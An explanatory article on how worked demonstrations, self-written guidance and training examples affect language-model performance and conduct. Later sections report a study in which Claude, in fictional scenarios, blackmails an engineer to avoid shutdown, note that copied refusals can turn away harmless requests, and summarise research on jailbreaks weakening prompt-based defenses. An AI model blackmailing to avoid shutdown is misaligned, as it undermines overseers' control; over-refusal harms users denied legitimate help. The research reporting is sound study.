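The model produced about a fifth to a third as many output tokens with the skill as it did with reasoning on. Writing each skill cost between $1.28 and $2.44, not counting the original attempts.

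The advice worked because the model kept making the same mistakes. In the retail task, it often looked up a customer with an email address it had made up, which accounted for 17 of the 18 tool errors in the records. One sentence in the skill warns against this. The coding agent did not need reasoning traces to find such faults, and adding them raised the score in retail but lowered it on spreadsheets. Singh and colleagues wrote each skill only once, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

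Guidance can also lower performance. Qwen3.6-27B's score on the retail task fell from 60.0% to 55.8% with its skill, and the researchers suspect that the added rules constrained a model that was already doing well. They didn't test a skill with reasoning switched on. The closest evidence comes from Meta's *Metacognitive Reuse* (2025), which turns steps that recur in a model's reasoning traces into a handbook of short, named instructions. Giving the model the relevant entries cut its reasoning tokens by up to 46%, with equal or better accuracy.

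#### When it fails

The most discouraging results come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested three methods of having a model write its own guidance, using three small models on five kinds of task. The best method was significantly better than both simple baselines (a step-by-step instruction and three worked demonstrations) in only 5 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Some of those gains came from the starting prompt rather than from anything the model had learned. On IFBench, for example, Gemma 4 E4B scored almost 7 points higher with one method than with the step-by-step instruction, but its score had been 1.2 points higher still before it revised the guidance.

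Worked demonstrations badly harmed Ministral's performance on mathematics. Notes distilled from its attempts at the training problems avoided that harm, but its score of 88.3% was less than a point higher than its score without demonstrations. In other cases the notes mainly helped the model follow the required format, and much of the gain vanished when another model extracted the answers. A clearer instruction or a schema would be a simpler remedy for formatting problems.

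The methods worked better when a model's failures resembled one another (the correlation between the variety of the failures and the size of the gain was −0.5). Before running distillation, a user can therefore read 20 or 30 wrong answers to see whether they share a cause. If most do, as in the retail task, the user may be able to write the missing rule in a few minutes. If nearly every answer is wrong for a different reason, a model is unlikely to find a rule that fixes them.

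## What the findings mean for hand-written demonstrations

Hand-written demonstrations usually teach a model several things at once, such as how to work out an answer, what format and tone to use, which policy an organisation follows and when exceptions apply. The experiments that found worse performance mostly used problems a model can solve by reasoning alone, such as exam questions. Their results are therefore a good reason to remove examples that teach reasoning, but a much weaker reason to remove examples that show what kind of answer somebody wants.

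### The jobs of a demonstration

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer its customers, and an experienced employee wrote one example for the prompt. In the example, a customer bought a kettle on 3 March, reports on 9 April that it has stopped working, and asks for a refund. In the reply, the employee apologises in one short sentence, counts 37 days since the purchase, explains that the shop gives refunds only within 30 days, and offers a free replacement because the kettle is faulty.

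Counting the days is reasoning, which a reasoning model can do without help. The rest of the reply shows what the shop wants, including the 30-day limit and the exception for faulty goods. A model cannot work these out for itself, just as it cannot work out the refund rule in the support-ticket prompt.

You can tell these jobs apart by imagining two capable new employees who have the instructions but not the example. If both would reach the same answer given enough time, the example only shows how to reason. If they could reach different but equally sensible answers, the example supplies something the instructions left out.

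| Job | In the kettle example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A way of reasoning | Counting the days | Wang, Liang and colleagues: losses of up to 35 points with long traces |
| Format | A few sentences, no list | Cheng and colleagues: gains that came only from formatting |
| Tone | One short apology | Little direct evidence |
| House policy | The 30-day limit | O'Brien and colleagues: large gains for GPT-5, though a written rule did about as well as 64 examples |
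| Where to draw a line | Faulty goods | Huang and Wang: gains for R1 on product reviews; *Confidently Wrong*: a 39-point loss for GPT-5.4 on contract clauses |

The last row shows that examples can also do harm in the other jobs. Two examples on either side of a boundary may teach a model where the boundary is, or they may bias it towards giving the same answer every time, as happened with the contract clauses.

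An example written for one purpose can also interfere with another. The examples in Jang and colleagues' economics tasks gave only answers, yet they led GPT-5.2 to estimate from nearby cases instead of using the formula it had learned. Similarly, if the shop includes the kettle example for its tone, the model may still copy the figure of 37 days into a reply to someone else.

The employee could avoid this by choosing a case that needs no calculation, such as a kettle that breaks the day after purchase. The example would still show the tone, and the instructions could state the 30-day limit and the exception for faulty goods. Tone is the hardest part to describe, so it is probably the best reason to keep a hand-written example. Most comparisons of prompts with and without examples score answers as right or wrong, so they provide little evidence of how well an example conveys tone.

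### Demonstrations of good conduct

Some demonstrations show how an assistant should behave, such as declining to help with a crime or admitting that it doesn't know something. They resemble demonstrations of house policy, because somebody has to choose the standard. The assistant also has to use judgement, because the next request will rarely match the example.

#### Early results with base models

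A few good examples in the prompt once greatly changed how models behaved. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied base models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. These models have learned to predict text but haven't been trained as assistants. When asked a question, a base model may repeat it or invent more questions.

Their prompt began with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three carefully written questions and answers. One question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer does more than refuse: it comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests constructive things to do. Two OpenAI models then rated the responses from 1 to 5, using 200 harmful requests for safety and 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness:

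| Model and prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, no examples | 1.57 | 3.05 |
| Llama-2-7b, ordinary examples | 1.97 | 3.32 |
| Llama-2-7b, retrieved examples | 2.17 | 3.98 |
| Llama-2-7b, description and 3 written examples | 4.29 | 4.22 |
| Llama-2-7b, description and 8 written examples | 4.97 | 4.08 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, tuned by its developer | 5.00 | 4.10 |

The improvement in safety cannot be credited entirely to the examples, because the description was added to the prompt at the same time. With the larger Llama-2-70b, the description and a single example about renewable energy raised the safety score from 1.50 to 4.88, even though the example contains nothing about harmful requests. Either the description caused most of the improvement, or the example's polite assistant manner was enough to make the model behave more safely.

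Lin and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind. They took responses from tuned models and checked, token by token, what the matching base model would have written next. The base model's most likely token was the same in 77.7% of positions. The differences were mostly stylistic, including greetings, linking words and safety disclaimers. They infer that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that a few examples can bring out the same style. If so, those examples would help an already tuned model much less.

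*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, suggests the effect is smaller. It tested the same prompt on nine base models, using two-turn conversations scored out of 10. The developers' tuned versions had higher average scores for all nine. For Llama 3 70B, the tuned version scored 8.74 and the base model with the prompt scored 6.40. Part of the original success also came from setting the temperature to zero. With that setting, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with three.

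The follow-up also shows how carefully demonstrations have to be written. With six good examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on the first turn. When Zhao and colleagues moved each answer to the next question, so that no answer matched its question, the score fell to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it reached with no examples.

Adding more good examples improved the Mistral model's first reply but made its second worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models overfit to the style of the examples. The original examples were all single exchanges, and extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, so examples written for a chat product should probably include a follow-up question.

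In these tests, removing the description of the assistant made no clear difference, which suggests that the examples mattered more. But the conversations tested general helpfulness, so they cannot show what made the models safer in the earlier study.

#### Tuned and reasoning models

The models people use today have already been extensively trained in how to behave, and examples affect them less predictably. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, against six kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). They added examples to role prompts, which tell the model that it is a safe assistant, and to task prompts, which tell it to generate safe responses.

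The examples raised the rate of safe responses by 2.0% on average with role prompts, but with task prompts they lowered it by 6.6% on average and by 21.2% in the worst case. Reasoning models were more vulnerable to both the jailbreaks and the harmful effect of examples.

The researchers explain that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. Their formula for the second effect makes the instruction's share of the model's attention roughly proportional to

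L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

where L₀ is the length of the instruction and L_F the length of the examples. A 20-token instruction followed by 380 tokens of examples would get about 5%. But the same arithmetic applies to a role prompt of 20 tokens, so dilution alone cannot explain why the two prompts reacted in opposite ways. The two instructions also differ only slightly in meaning, and a real system prompt could easily contain both. The result is a good reason to test examples of conduct before relying on them, but a poor basis for a general rule about which prompts should have them.

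Earlier research found that a few harmful answers on one narrow subject could make a model misbehave on others. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), this depends on how the prompt presents the answers. Susceptible models misbehaved more on other subjects when the harmful answers appeared as behaviour to continue than when they appeared as evidence to consult. A prompt that includes bad answers as a warning should therefore present them as quoted material, never as the assistant's own earlier replies.

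*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* does not establish that good examples in the assistant's voice spread good conduct as widely as bad ones spread bad conduct, and a well-trained model has less room to improve than to get worse.

These studies measure resistance to attack and the spread of misconduct, but most people who write examples of conduct have everyday situations in mind. A company may want its assistant to admit a mistake to a customer, or to ask before deleting a file. None of the studies compares how a reasoning model responds to examples of such behaviour with how it responds to a written statement of the same standard.

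Accuracy results cannot fill this gap, because copying from an example has different consequences for refusals than for mathematics. When a model copies a step from a mathematics example, it gives a wrong number, which the grader catches. If it copies a refusal, it may turn away a harmless request, and a test made up only of harmful requests would miss this because every refusal would count as a success. Someone who adds an example of declining to explain how to open a neighbour's lock should therefore also test the prompt with requests from a locked-out tenant and an apprentice locksmith.

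### Demonstrations used in training

Developers also train models on demonstrations. DeepSeek argues that training on human-written solutions can keep a model from finding better ways to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* calls such a model's performance "inherently capped" by the examples. Guo and colleagues kept this argument in the *Nature* version, where they describe the limit on exploration as a hypothesis. This is why they trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning from the start.

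R1 nevertheless started with thousands of curated examples. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek made the examples for R1 in several steps:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand problems.
2. DeepSeek kept the solutions that were correct and readable.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
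4. A language model rewrote the rest, with the annotators' versions as examples in its prompt.
5. People checked the results.

The annotators changed how the reasoning was written, but the method of solving each problem came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for the product, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. It also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much.

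Step 4 is few-shot prompting, which DeepSeek also used to keep DeepSeek-V3's answers to very simple sums short and well laid out. That prompt contained two solved addition problems. Neither use contradicts DeepSeek's advice against putting examples in prompts for R1, which did not exist yet. In both cases, the examples showed a style or layout to a model that could already do the task.

#### R1's scores at each stage

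DeepSeek published scores for three intermediate versions of R1, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, and CNMO 2024 is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for secondary schools:

| Model | Training | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 46.6 | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 |
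| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on the curated examples | 71.7 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| R1 | Dev3, then reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

The first two rows compare two ways of training the same base model. DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning the base model, not R1-Zero, on the curated examples, and then used reinforcement learning to produce Dev2. Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero in following instructions and 19 points lower in mathematics, but no model lost an ability it once had.

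Seen this way, the examples did rather well. A few thousand of them took the base model from 15.6% to 59.0% on AIME 2024, about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero gained from reinforcement learning. (The examples did depend on that training, since R1-Zero had written the solutions.)

DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. Human editing of those examples may also have contributed, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential that human editing leaves out. Fine-tuning the base model on the same number of unedited solutions would show how much of the gap comes from the editing.

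In the next row, reinforcement learning raised Dev1's AIME score by 15 points but its IF-Eval score by only 0.3. In these early stages, the curated examples therefore accounted for nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions, while reinforcement learning added the mathematical ability it lacked.

Dev3 shows that learning from examples does not have to hold a model back. DeepSeek again started from the base model and trained it only on the 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning at this stage. Most of the samples contained reasoning that Dev2 had generated and DeepSeek had filtered for correct answers. Dev3 scored 4.1 points higher than Dev2 on AIME and 3.4 points higher on CNMO. The AIME gain is only about one problem out of 30, but there is no sign that Dev3 was limited to the level of the model that wrote its examples.

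These scores cannot show whether human reasoning limits how well a model can perform, because a model wrote the original solutions to the reasoning problems at every stage. Testing DeepSeek's argument would require training a version of R1 on solutions that people worked out themselves.

The later stages restored R1's AIME score, but the final model is still 9.3 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points below it on GPQA Diamond. Human examples may be one reason. Another may be that, from Dev2 onwards, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance in a separate test.

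#### Reasons and advice

For conduct, the best evidence on training demonstrations comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional situations that give Claude a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, and further training reduced this by very different amounts:

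| Training demonstrations | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, and Claude discusses its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every transcript in the second row shows Claude resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, but the improvement was small. Adding the reasons led to a much larger one.

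Training on situations like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, even with the larger set. Training on the advice did better in those audits, although the advice resembled the test much less, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to talk about it. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned to recognise the test.

The topic alone was not enough. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

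Claude both generated these demonstrations and learned from them. People wrote mainly the constitution and the guidance for applying it. For this kind of training, people seem to be moving from writing examples to writing the standards the examples follow.

#### What carries over to prompts

Kutasov and colleagues tested training demonstrations, so their results are only indirect evidence about examples in a prompt. They also turned off extended thinking in these datasets, so the reasons are explanations addressed to the user. These explanations are much closer to a sentence or two in an example answer than to the long traces that lowered accuracy on AIME.

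To obtain transcripts that included Claude's reasons, the researchers added a short paragraph of principles to the system prompt while Claude wrote its responses, then deleted the paragraph before training. One version told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to leave final decisions to people. The paragraph contained no examples, but the responses discussed ethics more actively. A written standard can therefore change how a model explains its conduct, though the researchers compared it with giving no instruction, not with giving a set of examples.

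The finding about reasons suggests an easy experiment for anyone who keeps an example of conduct or policy in a prompt. In the kettle example, the words "because the kettle is faulty" identify the fact that decided the matter. Without them, the model might offer a replacement to every customer who misses the deadline. The shop could try three prompts: the example without the reason, the example with it, and the written rule alone. The most informative test case would be a customer who returns a working kettle after 37 days, because only a model that limits the exception to faulty kettles will refuse the replacement.
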